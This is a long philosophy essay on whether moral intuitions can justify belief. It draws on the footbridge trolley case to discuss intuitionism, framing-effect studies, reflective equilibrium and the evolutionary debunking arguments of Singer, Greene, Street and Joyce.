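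The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Intuitionists say that some moral beliefs are justified non-inferentially, that is, without being derived from other beliefs. Coherentists say that beliefs can support one another. Some philosophers, called naturalists, deny that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise.

Intuitionists can point out that the regress threatens more than morality. Maria believes it is raining because she sees the rain. If every belief needed support from another, she couldn't be justified in believing anything. Someone who thinks she should push the stranger also needs a belief that requires no further support. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's, and he based his case for utilitarianism partly on that.

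### What Ross, Audi and Huemer claim

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that we have seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, be just, do good, improve ourselves and not harm others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each always counts for or against an act but other duties can outweigh it. He thought that these duties are self-evident, as mathematical axioms are, and that people come to see them by thinking about particular cases. He did not think it self-evident what to do when the duties conflict, and he held that we have only "more or less probable opinions" about particular acts.

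In the footbridge case, the duty not to harm the stranger conflicts with the duty to help the five. On Ross's view, Maria can be certain that the stranger's death counts against pushing him and that the five lives count in favour. She can't be certain that pushing is wrong, so his view supports less than she claimed.

The American philosopher Robert Audi gave the standard definition of self-evidence. A claim is self-evident if it is true and anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it, and knows it if she believes it because of that understanding. A self-evident claim need not be obvious. For example, most people have to think for a moment to see that a woman could give birth to her own grandchild. Some obvious moral truths are also not self-evident. Sarah McGrath's example is that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone could understand this claim perfectly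 without being justified in believing it, presumably because he doesn't know what smoking does.

Audi's own moral example is that the agony of being burned with a red-hot poker is a reason not to burn someone. It is hard to imagine a person who understands this and needs an argument for it. "It is wrong to push the man" is a much weaker candidate for a claim that needs no argument, since about half of the visitors to Awad's website chose to push, and few of them can have misunderstood the story. The philosopher Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, raises a similar problem for anyone who thinks moral knowledge comes from understanding concepts. People who reject a moral claim may be mistaken, but their mistake doesn't seem to be like denying that a vixen is female.

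Michael Huemer's version of intuitionism doesn't rely on self-evidence. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, on his blog Fake Nous, he describes intuitions as initial intellectual appearances, meaning that something seems true when we think about it, without an argument having led us there. His principle, phenomenal conservatism, is that if something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, you have some justification for believing it unless you have reason to doubt it. The principle covers sight and memory as well as morality. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently pointing arrowheads still look unequal after you measure them, but you no longer believe that they are.

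Applied to the footbridge, the principle works like this:

1. Maria thinks about the case, and it seems to her that pushing the man would be wrong.
2. She believes that it would be wrong because it seems so, and not because a theory implies it.
3. She therefore has some justification for the belief.
4. She considers reasons against it. It also seems to her that five deaths are worse than one, and many thoughtful people would push.
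5. Her belief is justified overall only if her original justification survives these reasons.

Haidt and other psychologists define an intuition partly as a sudden feeling of good or bad, while Bedke and the philosophers he discusses mean a state in which some claim seems true, which takes more than a racing heart. A father who winces during his daughter's vaccination has a feeling, but the injection doesn't seem wrong to him. Some philosophers, among them Antti Kauppinen, think that an emotion can itself present an act as wrong, as indignation presents something as unjust. If so, Maria's recoil could be her intuition, but only if it presents the push as wrong and not merely as horrible.

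The third and fifth steps are easy to confuse. An intuition may give Maria some justification without settling the matter, just as one witness's statement is evidence but may not be enough to convict. Critics often complain that people appeal to intuition to end an argument. That is fair to say of someone who jumps from the first step to the fifth, but Huemer claims only that the intuition gives Maria some initial justification.

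Even this modest claim may be too permissive. If it seems to a man that his town should drive out foreigners, Huemer's principle gives him some justification for believing it. Huemer can reply that other things the man knows easily outweigh that justification. Other philosophers hold that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process, however it feels to the believer. On their view the man probably has no justification, but Maria can no longer tell whether she has any by considering only how the case seems to her.

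### From instinct to "ought"

Some people argue that killing is wrong because humans have a natural aversion to it. Hume's warning about passing from "is" to "ought" applies here, because the premise is about what humans are like and the conclusion is about what they should do. The argument needs another premise, such as "whatever humans instinctively recoil from is wrong".

The premise that we should follow our instincts is itself a moral claim, and a bad one. The volunteers in *Simulating Murder* recoiled from drawing a rubber knife across a man's throat, though doing so did him no wrong. People also seem to have instincts that few would trust as a guide. The football fans in Hein's experiment were less willing to take on pain for a rival supporter than for one of their own. Even if an inborn suspicion of outsiders explains this, it doesn't follow that a rival's pain matters less. Someone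 might answer that we should follow only our good instincts, but they would then need some other way of telling which are good, and the fact that these are instincts would no longer support their conclusion.

Maria doesn't have to argue from how things seem to how they are. When she sees rain, she doesn't infer that it is wet outside from the premise that it looks wet. Intuitionists say that she likewise doesn't infer that pushing is wrong from the premise that it seems wrong to her, so Hume's gap is no objection to them. Learning that the intuition was inborn would add nothing to her justification, since on Huemer's principle an intuition she picked up at nursery would justify her just as well. Learning where it came from could at most give her a new reason to doubt it.

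### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the 2012 study of psychopathic offenders, thinks we already have enough reasons for doubt. People's moral views affect their own interests, so they are likely to be biased. They often disagree with no sign of who is right. Emotion clouds their judgement, the way someone presents a case can mislead them, and some moral beliefs may come from suspect sources, such as the influence of the rich and powerful. He compares relying on an intuition that others don't share to picking one thermometer from a box of a hundred, knowing that some are unreliable. It would be foolish to trust the reading without checking it.

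Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that some intuitions can justify beliefs once we have checked them, but he thinks the check changes the kind of justification they give. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (Ballantyne and Thurow 2013) presents his argument as a dilemma. Someone with a moral intuition either has some reason to think it is reliable or doesn't. If she doesn't, her belief is unjustified. If she does, her justification depends on that reason, so it is inferential. Either way, intuitionism fails, at least for anyone who knows how unreliable moral intuitions can be.

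Much of his evidence comes from framing effects, in which people's judgements change with the wording or order of cases although nothing relevant has changed. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill described flipping the switch to some people as an act that would kill one person, and to others as an act that would save five. On average, the first group slightly disagreed with flipping it and the second slightly agreed.

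Defenders of intuition sometimes reply that ordinary people's mistakes don't matter much because philosophers have trained their intuitions. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, calls this the expertise defence and notes that it is fairly easy to test. The largest test is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or one in which a lever drops a man into the boxcar's path, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

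| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People thought much worse of flipping the switch if they had just judged the push or the drop. The share who rated the switch and the push the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

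The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as the others. It also affected those who said they had expertise on these dilemmas or already held a stable opinion about them. Among the 99 professors specialising in ethics whose answers the researchers could compare, 26% of those who saw the switch first rated the two cases equally, compared with 56% of those who saw the other case first. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long over the dilemmas, but the order affected them just as much.

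Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will certainly save 200. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the options were worded as lives saved, and 79% did when they were worded as deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

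Unlike in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, the order of the dilemmas made no significant difference to whether the philosophers endorsed the principle of double effect (59% when the switch case came first, 62% when it came second). The researchers still doubt that the best-known writers on these dilemmas would change their answers with the order, though they have found no level of expertise that protects people from order effects.

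Even if the order effect reflects reasoning, either the people who saw the push first or those who saw the switch first must be missing something. A person who has just condemned the push may notice that flipping the switch also kills someone, and so judge it more harshly. But people who saw the switch first could have made the same comparison when they reached the push, and most of them still rated the push as worse.

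Ratings of the push moved by only 0.3 points, while ratings of the switch moved by a full point. So Maria's intuition that pushing is wrong is fairly stable, but her intuition that it is all right to flip the switch is less stable.

### How often a judgement would have changed

Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objects that Sinnott-Armstrong never says how often framing changes people's minds, which matters because even good eyesight is sometimes wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief isn't justified if it is reasonable to put its chance of error as high as 45%, so she asks whether framing makes error that likely.

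Participants in a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron read two versions of a story in which Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Kathy is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of the people who read about the stranger first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the judgement of about 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have given the same answer either way.

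She did the same for every suitable study she could find. Even where framing had a significant effect, an average of about 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other framing. The footbridge case was especially stable. In a 2008 study, 94% of people accepted flipping the switch when they saw that case first and 78% when they saw it after the footbridge case, but 46% accepted pushing in one order and 48% in the other. She left out Petrinovich and O'Neill's study because it asked what people would choose, not whether the act was morally wrong.

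The estimate of 80% may be too high because it assumes that everyone whose mind changes moves in the same direction. In the car experiment, up to 12% of people could have moved the other way. If 12% did, the order changed 46% of minds, 34% in one direction and 12% in the other, and the overall difference would still be 22 points. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue that researchers can't measure the extent of framing effects by comparing different people. They tested the same people under both framings and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against some moral judgements.

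Several influences may also act on a judgement at once. If each had a 20% chance of changing it and they worked independently, three of them would change it about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody has tested whether framing effects add up like this. She also expects everyday judgements to be steadier than judgements about dilemmas, because in other areas framing matters less when people hold strong opinions. Hardly anyone, for example, would change their mind about torturing a child because of how a question was worded.

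A stable intuition can still be false, just as a thermometer can consistently read five degrees too high. Demaree-Cotton's reply weakens one of Sinnott-Armstrong's reasons for doubt, but people could agree about the footbridge case regardless of the order in which cases are presented and all be wrong.

He also argues from disagreement, which is a stronger objection to Maria's verdict than to the beliefs behind it. People who would push the man and people who wouldn't generally agree that his death counts against pushing and that the five lives count in favour. They disagree about which counts for more, and Ross never thought that self-evident. Bedke adds that the thermometer comparison exaggerates the problem, since it can be reasonable to believe your own eyes even after learning that something looked different to someone else.

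### Whether checking an intuition replaces it

Ballantyne and Thurow accept for the sake of argument that Maria must check her intuition, but deny that this makes her justification inferential. Philosophers often illustrate the point with a factory. You see a widget that looks red, and someone tells you that red lamps are lighting the room, which gives you a reason to doubt your eyes. Then you find out that there are no red lamps. You are again justified in believing that the widget is red, because you can see that it is. You didn't infer its colour from the absence of red lamps, since you couldn't work out the colour of an unseen widget that way.

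Maria could likewise find out that her view of the push doesn't depend on the order of the cases. This would remove a reason for doubt, but it wouldn't imply that pushing is wrong, so her justification would still come from the intuition. Demaree-Cotton makes the same point. Maria may infer from facts about framing effects that her intuition is justified, but she doesn't infer from them that pushing is wrong.

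Schwind (2019), in *Do Psychological Defeaters Undermine Foundationalism in Moral Epistemology?*, thinks this reply works only for weak doubts. If an unreliable stranger mentions red lamps, you can simply dismiss him. But if the doubt is plausible and comes from a source you trust, Schwind argues, your answer to it becomes part of what justifies your belief. He adds that the psychological evidence about moral intuitions may well be that serious. But he thinks intuitionists can accept this if the answer contains no moral claim. "My view doesn't depend on the order of the cases" is a fact about Maria's psychology, so it needs no moral support and the regress doesn't start again.

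Schwind's answer seems to save intuitionism from the regress, though it requires giving up the idea that an informed person can rely on the intuition alone. Sinnott-Armstrong is right that someone who knows about these experiments should check her intuitions before relying on them. But an intuition that passes the check can still help justify the claim, since without it Maria would have no reason to think the push wrong.

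### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers seldom examine an intuition alone. Most moral philosophers now use some form of reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in 1971, in which they adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset or frightened, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Maria's judgement in her armchair would count as one, unlike that of a man panicking on a real footbridge.

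Suppose someone judges that it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people, but permissible to flip a switch that diverts it towards one workman. The principle "always save the most lives" fits only the second judgement. The principle of double effect fits both, so she provisionally adopts it. Then she considers the loop case, in which the workman's body has to stop the boxcar, and it seems to her that she may still turn it. Since his death is now the means of saving the five, she must give up the principle, restrict it or change her mind about the loop. A ban on using one's own muscles to kill someone as a means would fit all three judgements. But she may find it impossible to believe that pushing a man with a pole is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor for the same purpose.

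In what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, people only look for principles that fit the judgements they already have. He favoured the wide kind, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what they know from other fields, including psychology. They can revise any judgement along the way. Maria's intuition that the push is wrong is evidence, but a good enough theory may give her reason to reject it, just as measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion gives her reason to reject how they look. She may end up with a better-supported belief that pushing is wrong, or decide that she ought to push.

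Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a coherentist answer to the regress, on which a person's beliefs are justified because they support one another. But false beliefs can support one another too. Someone who refused to give up the belief that we ought to kill people at random might reach an equilibrium that includes it. Defenders of the method compare such a person to a scientist who follows every procedure but won't give up creationism. The comparison seems right, but it suggests that the starting judgements need some credibility of their own, which Huemer's principle was meant to give them.

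Framing effects are a problem here too, because a philosopher who considers the push case before the switch case may start from different judgements and settle on different principles. She can partly correct for this by considering the cases in both orders and giving less weight to those where her answer changes.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argued in 2005 that reflective equilibrium gives intuitions about cases too much weight. He thinks people react more strongly to pushing someone to their death than to flipping a switch that kills them because humans evolved when killing was possible only at close range, and that the difference between the two ways of killing has no moral importance. If he is right, matching this reaction doesn't count in a moral theory's favor. Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium lets people take Singer's explanation into account and drop the intuition.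 Singer answers that a method flexible enough to allow this is "close to vacuous", since it permits any way of arguing about morality.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge that the method is empty, but thinks it still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified, or excluding any class, before the reflection begins. Singer would therefore break the method's rules if he dismissed every intuition about particular cases from the start. He may still argue against them one at a time, and Maria would then have to decide whether he is right about why pushing seems wrong to her, and whether that is a reason to stop believing that it is.

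## Whether an intuition's origin can discredit it

Singer could be right about why pushing seems wrong to Maria without changing her mind. Every belief has a cause, and people often come to believe true things for odd reasons. To discredit her belief, he needs a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because of the process that produced it.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates how a belief's origin can discredit it with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you found out somebody had slipped you the pill, you could no longer trust your belief, because you would have held it whoever had won. You would lose your justification even though the belief is true, and you could regain it by looking up the battle.

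The general form is this:

1. A person holds a belief because of a certain process.
2. That process does not track the truth about the belief's subject. It would tend to produce the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. The person has no other good support for the belief.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

The first premise is empirical. In the Waterloo case the second is too, because historians can check the belief against letters and dispatches. Nobody can check a moral belief against the moral facts in that way, so anyone who says a process misses the moral truth has to assume something about what makes acts right or wrong.

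Greene (2010), in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he labelled a work in progress, gives the example of research finding that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race ought to be irrelevant. No experiment could establish that assumption, though hardly anyone would demand experimental evidence for it.

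### Singer and Greene on the footbridge

A selective debunking argument is meant to discredit some moral beliefs but not others. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) applies one to the intuition that pushing the stranger is worse than flipping the switch. He traces this intuition to an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the method of killing is a million years old or two hundred. He accepts that this last step needs a moral argument and that brain data alone can't prove it.

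Singer's account of the intuition's origin is the weaker part of his case. He relied partly on Greene's early report that people who approve of pushing take longer to answer, a pattern other researchers later traced to a few easy dilemmas. An inborn aversion to close-up violence also fits badly with toddlers who hit cheerfully, and with adults who dislike firing a replica gun. But Singer could drop the evolutionary story, because even if people learned in childhood to recoil from pushing, he could still ask why the method of killing should matter.

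Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), attacks deontological theories as well as intuitions. He imagines a friend, Alice, who praises some of the people she dates for their wit or kindness and complains that others are dull. After many dates, you notice that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. You can conclude, without examining her reasons, that they are rationalisations.

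Philosophers have built intricate theories of rights that allow flipping the switch but forbid pushing the stranger, which is also the act that upsets people. Kant could have explained this match by supposing that God gave us feelings that fit the moral law. Greene thinks the best explanation that doesn't appeal to God is that the theories are rationalisations of the feelings. He describes this as an inductive inference from the evidence, not a deduction of an "ought" from an "is".

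Greene's comparison with Alice, who is drawn to tall men but says she likes their wit, is unfair in one respect. Height has nothing to do with wit, so we can tell that she is wrong about her own reasons. A moral emotion, however, might respond to something that matters. If Alice had liked exactly those men who made her laugh, we would have no reason to doubt her explanation. Greene therefore has to show that the emotion responds to something irrelevant. He also denies that every by-product of evolution is a mistake, since he sees nothing wrong with loving an adopted child or using contraception. So his case against the footbridge intuition depends more on what triggers it than on how long ago it evolved.

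### Whether the science does any work

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, puts the argument from morally irrelevant factors in roughly this form:

1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to features that make a harm "personal", such as shoving someone at close quarters.
2. Those features are morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant and deserve no weight, unlike intuitions in favour of the greater good.

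Berker thinks this is the best version available, because simpler ones fail. An intuition's emotional origin counts against it only if emotions are bad guides to morality. Calling it a mental shortcut doesn't discredit it either, because we can tell that a shortcut is unreliable only if we know the right answers, and some shortcuts never fail. Checking whether a number's digits add up to a multiple of three, for example, always shows whether the number is divisible by three. An evolutionary origin can't discredit just one of the two sorts of intuition, since evolution presumably shaped the brains of people who favour saving the five as much as the brains of people who recoil from pushing.

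His main complaint is that neuroscience contributes nothing even to the best version of the argument. We could delete the word "emotional" from the first premise without weakening the argument, and it would be just as good if a single process produced every moral intuition. The argument depends on which features people respond to and on whether those features matter, and philosophers answer the second question by consulting their moral intuitions. A deontologist can also use the same argument against people who only count lives, by saying that they ignore something that matters, such as the fact that the stranger gets nothing in return for dying. The two sides are then back to their old dispute about which moral theory is more plausible.

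Berker also doubts the first premise, and cites a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable so that it swings them clear, but it will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push, although you would be killing someone at close quarters. Greene's later experiments largely account for this case, because they found that muscular force made harm seem worse only when the harm was a means to an end, and the bystander's death is a side effect.

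Greene accepts that his argument depends on a moral judgement that science can't supply, but he maintains that the argument needs the science too. Even people who were sure that race should be irrelevant couldn't conclude that juries had been unfair without the finding that race had influenced them. Greene's own finding is that people are about twice as likely to approve of dropping the stranger through a trapdoor as of pushing him by hand or with a pole. Hardly any moral theory treats the use of muscle as important in itself. Doubts about whether the plan would work explain little of people's reluctance, since allowing for them reduced the gap between the switch and footbridge ratings by only about 10%.

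Greene has the stronger case in this exchange. Berker compares neuroscience to a friend who suggests a theorem that might help with a proof. The suggestion is useful, but the finished proof doesn't depend on it. The argument does depend on the finding about muscle, and fails without it. Berker's comparison does fit brain scans, and Greene agrees that psychologists could have supported his theory without them.

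The finding's implications are less clear. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argued in 2012 that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to justify treating the two cases differently but doesn't discredit deontology. Dale and Gawronski, crediting Kumar and Campbell, point out that people may be too reluctant to push the stranger because it takes force, but they may equally be too ready to flip the switch because it doesn't. If force is irrelevant, people should give the same answer to cases that differ only in force, but the experiments can't show which answer is right.

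Muscle doesn't account for the whole intuition either, since about two in five people still disapproved of using the trapdoor. A deontologist could dismiss the effect of muscle as a mistake and say that these objectors had noticed something important, such as the use of a man as a means. Greene expects every factor that pushes people away from utilitarian answers to look irrelevant once psychologists have identified it. But people would have to make a moral judgement about each factor, and they may not judge as he expects.

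In 2018 the philosopher Peter Königs examined Greene's attempts to answer Berker and concluded that neither the dual-process theory nor the neuroscience behind it had been shown to advance moral theory. This criticism largely does not apply to the experiments with poles and trapdoors, because their results would matter just as much if all moral judgements came from one process.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, doubts that an intuition's origin matters at all. He discusses one version of Greene's example, in which a half-brother and half-sister, both sterilised, meet as adults and fall in love. Greene argues that if people condemn the couple because of an aversion that evolved to prevent birth defects, and have no other reason to, they should stop. Lott replies that the evolutionary explanation adds nothing to this argument. If people have a good reason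 to condemn the couple, the aversion's origin doesn't weaken that reason. If they have none, they should stop regardless of where the aversion came from.

Lott's reply works only if the aversion was never a reason in itself. On Huemer's principle, if the couple's behaviour seems wrong to people, they have some justification for believing that it is wrong, and learning why it seems wrong could remove that justification. So debunking arguments threaten people who rely on their intuitions more than people who already demanded a further reason.

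### Automatic responses to unfamiliar problems

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) gives another argument, which doesn't need a list of irrelevant factors. It starts from a comparison with a camera that has automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for portraits and landscapes because the manufacturer knew people would photograph them. A photographer who tries something new has to adjust the camera by hand.

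Greene thinks that moral judgement is similar. With Lott's account of the details, the argument runs as follows:

1. Deontological judgements come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and utilitarian ones mainly from conscious reasoning.
2. Automatic responses are reliable only when trial and error has shaped them, whether in a person's own life, in the history of her culture or in the evolution of her species.
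3. A problem is unfamiliar if people have too little of that experience with it.
4. So people who face unfamiliar problems should rely less on automatic responses and more on reasoning.
5. So they should give less weight to deontological judgements about those problems.

Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliable instincts about problems of this sort, just as it would be if someone drove like an expert on her first attempt. He points out that this holds on any view of what a good answer is, and he hopes to avoid Berker's objection that way. A deontologist and a utilitarian could both accept the first four steps.

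Unfamiliar problems are hard to identify. Greene suggests that a problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do while agreeing on the non-moral facts. Disagreement seems a poor guide, because people have plenty of experience of murder and have still disagreed for centuries about whether to execute murderers.

The footbridge case is also an awkward example. Singer sees pushing someone to his death as a kind of violence our ancestors knew, and the switch as new. Greene needs the footbridge to be unfamiliar too. He can say that the push is familiar but its result is not, since pushing people off bridges almost never saves anyone. Cushman's theory of action aversion would support him, because a learned dislike of pushing can't be a good guide to the unusual case in which pushing does some good.

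The principle also applies when people feel nothing. An official who calmly signs an order for torture can't see or hear the victim, so he should not treat his calm as a sign that the order is acceptable. Greene makes a similar point about poverty. People feel obliged to help a child drowning in front of them but not a child dying on another continent, and he thinks they should distrust the lack of feeling in the second case.

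A critic can accept all this and still reject the fifth step, because reasoning needn't lead to utilitarian answers. In 2010 Greene cited four findings as evidence that it tends to. In one, trick puzzles seemed to make people more utilitarian, but later researchers twice failed to repeat the result. The evidence from patients with frontal damage has held up better. Dale and Gawronski argue that research with the CNI model undermines the first step. Experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski add to the doubt, because thinking about reasons mainly made people more sensitive to moral norms.

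Sackris and Dale (2024), in *Some Socratic Modesty*, describe how reflection can turn people against flipping the switch. Their students became less sure about flipping it after reading a 1977 article by the philosopher John Taurek. In a version of his argument adapted to this case, the workman on the side track controls the switch himself. Most people would not say he must turn the boxcar onto himself to save five strangers. But if he needn't make that sacrifice, it is hard to see why a bystander may impose it on him. Thomson, who had long thought the bystander may flip the switch, changed her mind in 2008 for a similar reason.

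Ezio Di Nucci tested this by first giving participants a version of the case in which they could send the boxcar towards the five, one stranger or themselves. When they then considered the ordinary switch case, more than 60% were unwilling to flip the switch, whereas most people usually approve. Sackris and Dale take this as a sign that careful reasoning may favour leaving the boxcar alone. It could also be another order effect, like those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, so we can't tell from the result which answer is better. Still, it shows that people can't identify the reasoned answer just by picking the one that saves the most lives.

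Professional philosophers, who reason about such cases for a living, mostly accept the usual verdicts. In surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 68% would flip the switch and 22% would push the stranger. Greene replies that philosophers who reject the push are mainly using their reasoning to organise intuitions they already had. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give this some support, because the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements as much as other people's. But a critic could ask what reasoning Greene would accept as the real source of a deontological judgement. He does give one example, which is Kant's view that it is wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. That conclusion went against most people's feelings and still embarrasses Kant's followers.

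The part of Greene's argument that survives is the sensible rule that people facing unfamiliar problems should think hard before trusting a strong feeling or the lack of one. His broader aim, which a deontologist could share, is what he calls a "double-wide reflective equilibrium", in which people take scientific knowledge of their own minds into account when they adjust their judgements and principles.

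### If evolution shaped every moral belief

Singer and Greene want to discredit some moral beliefs and keep others. In 2006 Joyce and the philosopher Sharon Street published global versions of the argument, which threaten nearly all moral beliefs.

Street's target is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. She starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. A realist must then say one of two things:

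- Selection had no connection with the moral truths. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if people's values matched them.
- Selection led people towards the moral truths. The realist must then claim that our ancestors left more offspring because they grasped these truths. Street thinks there is a better explanation. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children raised more of them, whether or not the feeling was correct.

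Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Joyce concludes, more sceptically, that moral beliefs are unjustified unless somebody finds independent support for them. Darwin's imaginary people who lived like hive-bees illustrate the worry, since they would have been as sure of their duty to kill as Maria is that she mustn't push the stranger.

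The argument would prove too much if it discredited every belief that comes from an evolved brain. But someone who believed that a cave was empty when it held a lion was likely to die young, so selection should have favoured true beliefs about such dangers. As Berker explains, Street's and Joyce's arguments both depend on the claim that moral beliefs could help people to reproduce without being true. This claim might allow Street and Joyce to doubt morality without also doubting mathematics and science, including the theory of evolution on which they rely.

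In 2011 Guy Kahane argued that arguments meant to discredit only some moral beliefs by their evolutionary origin are liable to discredit them all. Singer rejects the intuition about pushing but keeps the belief that five deaths are worse than one, which assumes that death or suffering is bad. Evolution easily explains that assumption, since an animal that didn't mind pain or danger would have been unlikely to survive long. If an evolutionary origin discredits the aversion to pushing, it seems to discredit the belief that suffering is bad as well. Without that belief, a utilitarian would have no basis for counting five deaths as worse than one.

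Singer had partly anticipated this. He thinks the belief about five deaths is a rational intuition, closer to Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally than to the aversion to pushing someone. Evolution is unlikely to have produced a concern for all human beings as such, because people who cared as much for strangers as for their own children would have left fewer descendants. In 2012 he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek developed this answer, arguing that people evolved the ability to reason because it was useful, and that reason then let them grasp truths that did not help them survive, as it has in advanced mathematics.

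One weakness of this answer is that it still relies on the belief that suffering is bad, because the principle that everyone's good matters equally doesn't specify what anyone's good is. A utilitarian could reply that someone in agony doesn't need to trust an evolved belief, because she feels how bad the agony is. That is plausible for her own pain, and impartiality would extend it to other people's. But a sceptic will say that she feels only how much she dislikes the pain, and that natural selection explains this dislike.

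Singer's argument is also weak because the belief in impartiality may have a cause other than reason. Singer suggests that many people's views on abortion and euthanasia come from nearly 2,000 years of Christianity, but Christians have also taught that all people are equal before God. If religious history discredits those views, it's unclear why it wouldn't discredit the belief in equality. Berker thinks Singer is wrong to divide moral judgements into those with an evolutionary or cultural origin and those with a rational basis, since a judgement can have both.

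Realists have another reply, which David Enoch set out in 2010. He accepts that moral truths had no influence on evolution, but assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them survive, so their values would then roughly match the moral truth even though neither caused the other.

Critics object that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in doubt. He can answer that nobody could defend eyesight without at some point trusting what they see. This reply seems fair against a sceptic who doubts everything at once, but it doesn't help sort good intuitions from bad ones. Suspicion of outsiders may have helped people survive just as concern for companions did, so we need some other reason to trust the concern and reject the suspicion. Enoch's reply might support Maria's belief that the stranger's suffering counts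 against pushing him, but it doesn't support her verdict that five lives can't outweigh that suffering.

Street's argument may also explain less about harm than it first seems to. If the inborn part of the aversion is only a dislike of other people's distress, selection doesn't directly explain why Maria distinguishes means from side effects or condemns slander. She would have learned those judgements, and to discredit them a critic would have to show a fault in how she learned them.

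### Intuitions trained by experience

Railton thinks that many moral intuitions deserve some trust because of how people acquire them. As Greene describes his view, intuition can be flexible and intelligent and reflect a lifetime of hard-won experience. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore her. On Railton's view, someone who has spent decades among other people may similarly sense that a plan is cruel or that a man can't be trusted.

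Nichols's work on rule learning supports a related defence. The nursery child who infers from a few scoldings that a rule covers only what people do is reasoning well from her evidence. If Maria learned in this way to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, we can't dismiss her intuition as a blind reflex.

But the child has learned only which rule her teacher enforces. A child in a slave-owning household could infer just as skilfully that masters may hit slaves and that slaves may not hit back. Good statistical learning shows people what their community forbids. To conclude that the forbidden acts are wrong, they must also assume that the community is a decent guide to morality, which is a moral premise. So people who defend intuitions by pointing to their origins rely on moral assumptions, as their critics do.

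The defence is stronger if people learn the aversion from their victims' distress. Suppose two boys become equally averse to hitting, one because his sister cries when he hits her and the other because his father shouts at him. If suffering matters morally, the first boy learned his aversion from something morally important, while the second learned his from his father's anger, which might be just as strong over something morally trivial, such as a broken vase.

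In his 2017 reply to Railton, Greene argued that trustworthy intuitions need experience that is representative of the problem and training that rewards the right responses. He thinks everyday life provides both well enough for dealings between neighbours. Public disputes between groups are different, because each group may simply train its members to share its view. Invented dilemmas provide poor data because they reverse the usual results of violent acts. He and Railton still agree that moral philosophers can't make progress without understanding how intuitions work.

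A defender of Maria's intuition can use Greene's point about data. Someone on a real bridge who believed that killing a stranger would save five people would very probably be wrong about the boxcar, the stranger's weight or the alternatives. Experience may therefore have given Maria a good response to real cases. It is a separate question whether that response is also right in the imaginary case, where the story guarantees the result, and few people will ever need to answer it.

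How much trust the aversion to harming deserves depends partly on how children learn it. If they learned not to hit mainly from their victims' distress, that would support Railton. If they learned it mainly from scolding, the aversion would be only as reliable as the adults who scolded them. It would also help to know how quickly the aversion fades once people learn that an act hurts nobody, since an aversion that persists is responding to something other than harm. The mock attacks seem to favour the critics, but the volunteers had little chance to adjust.

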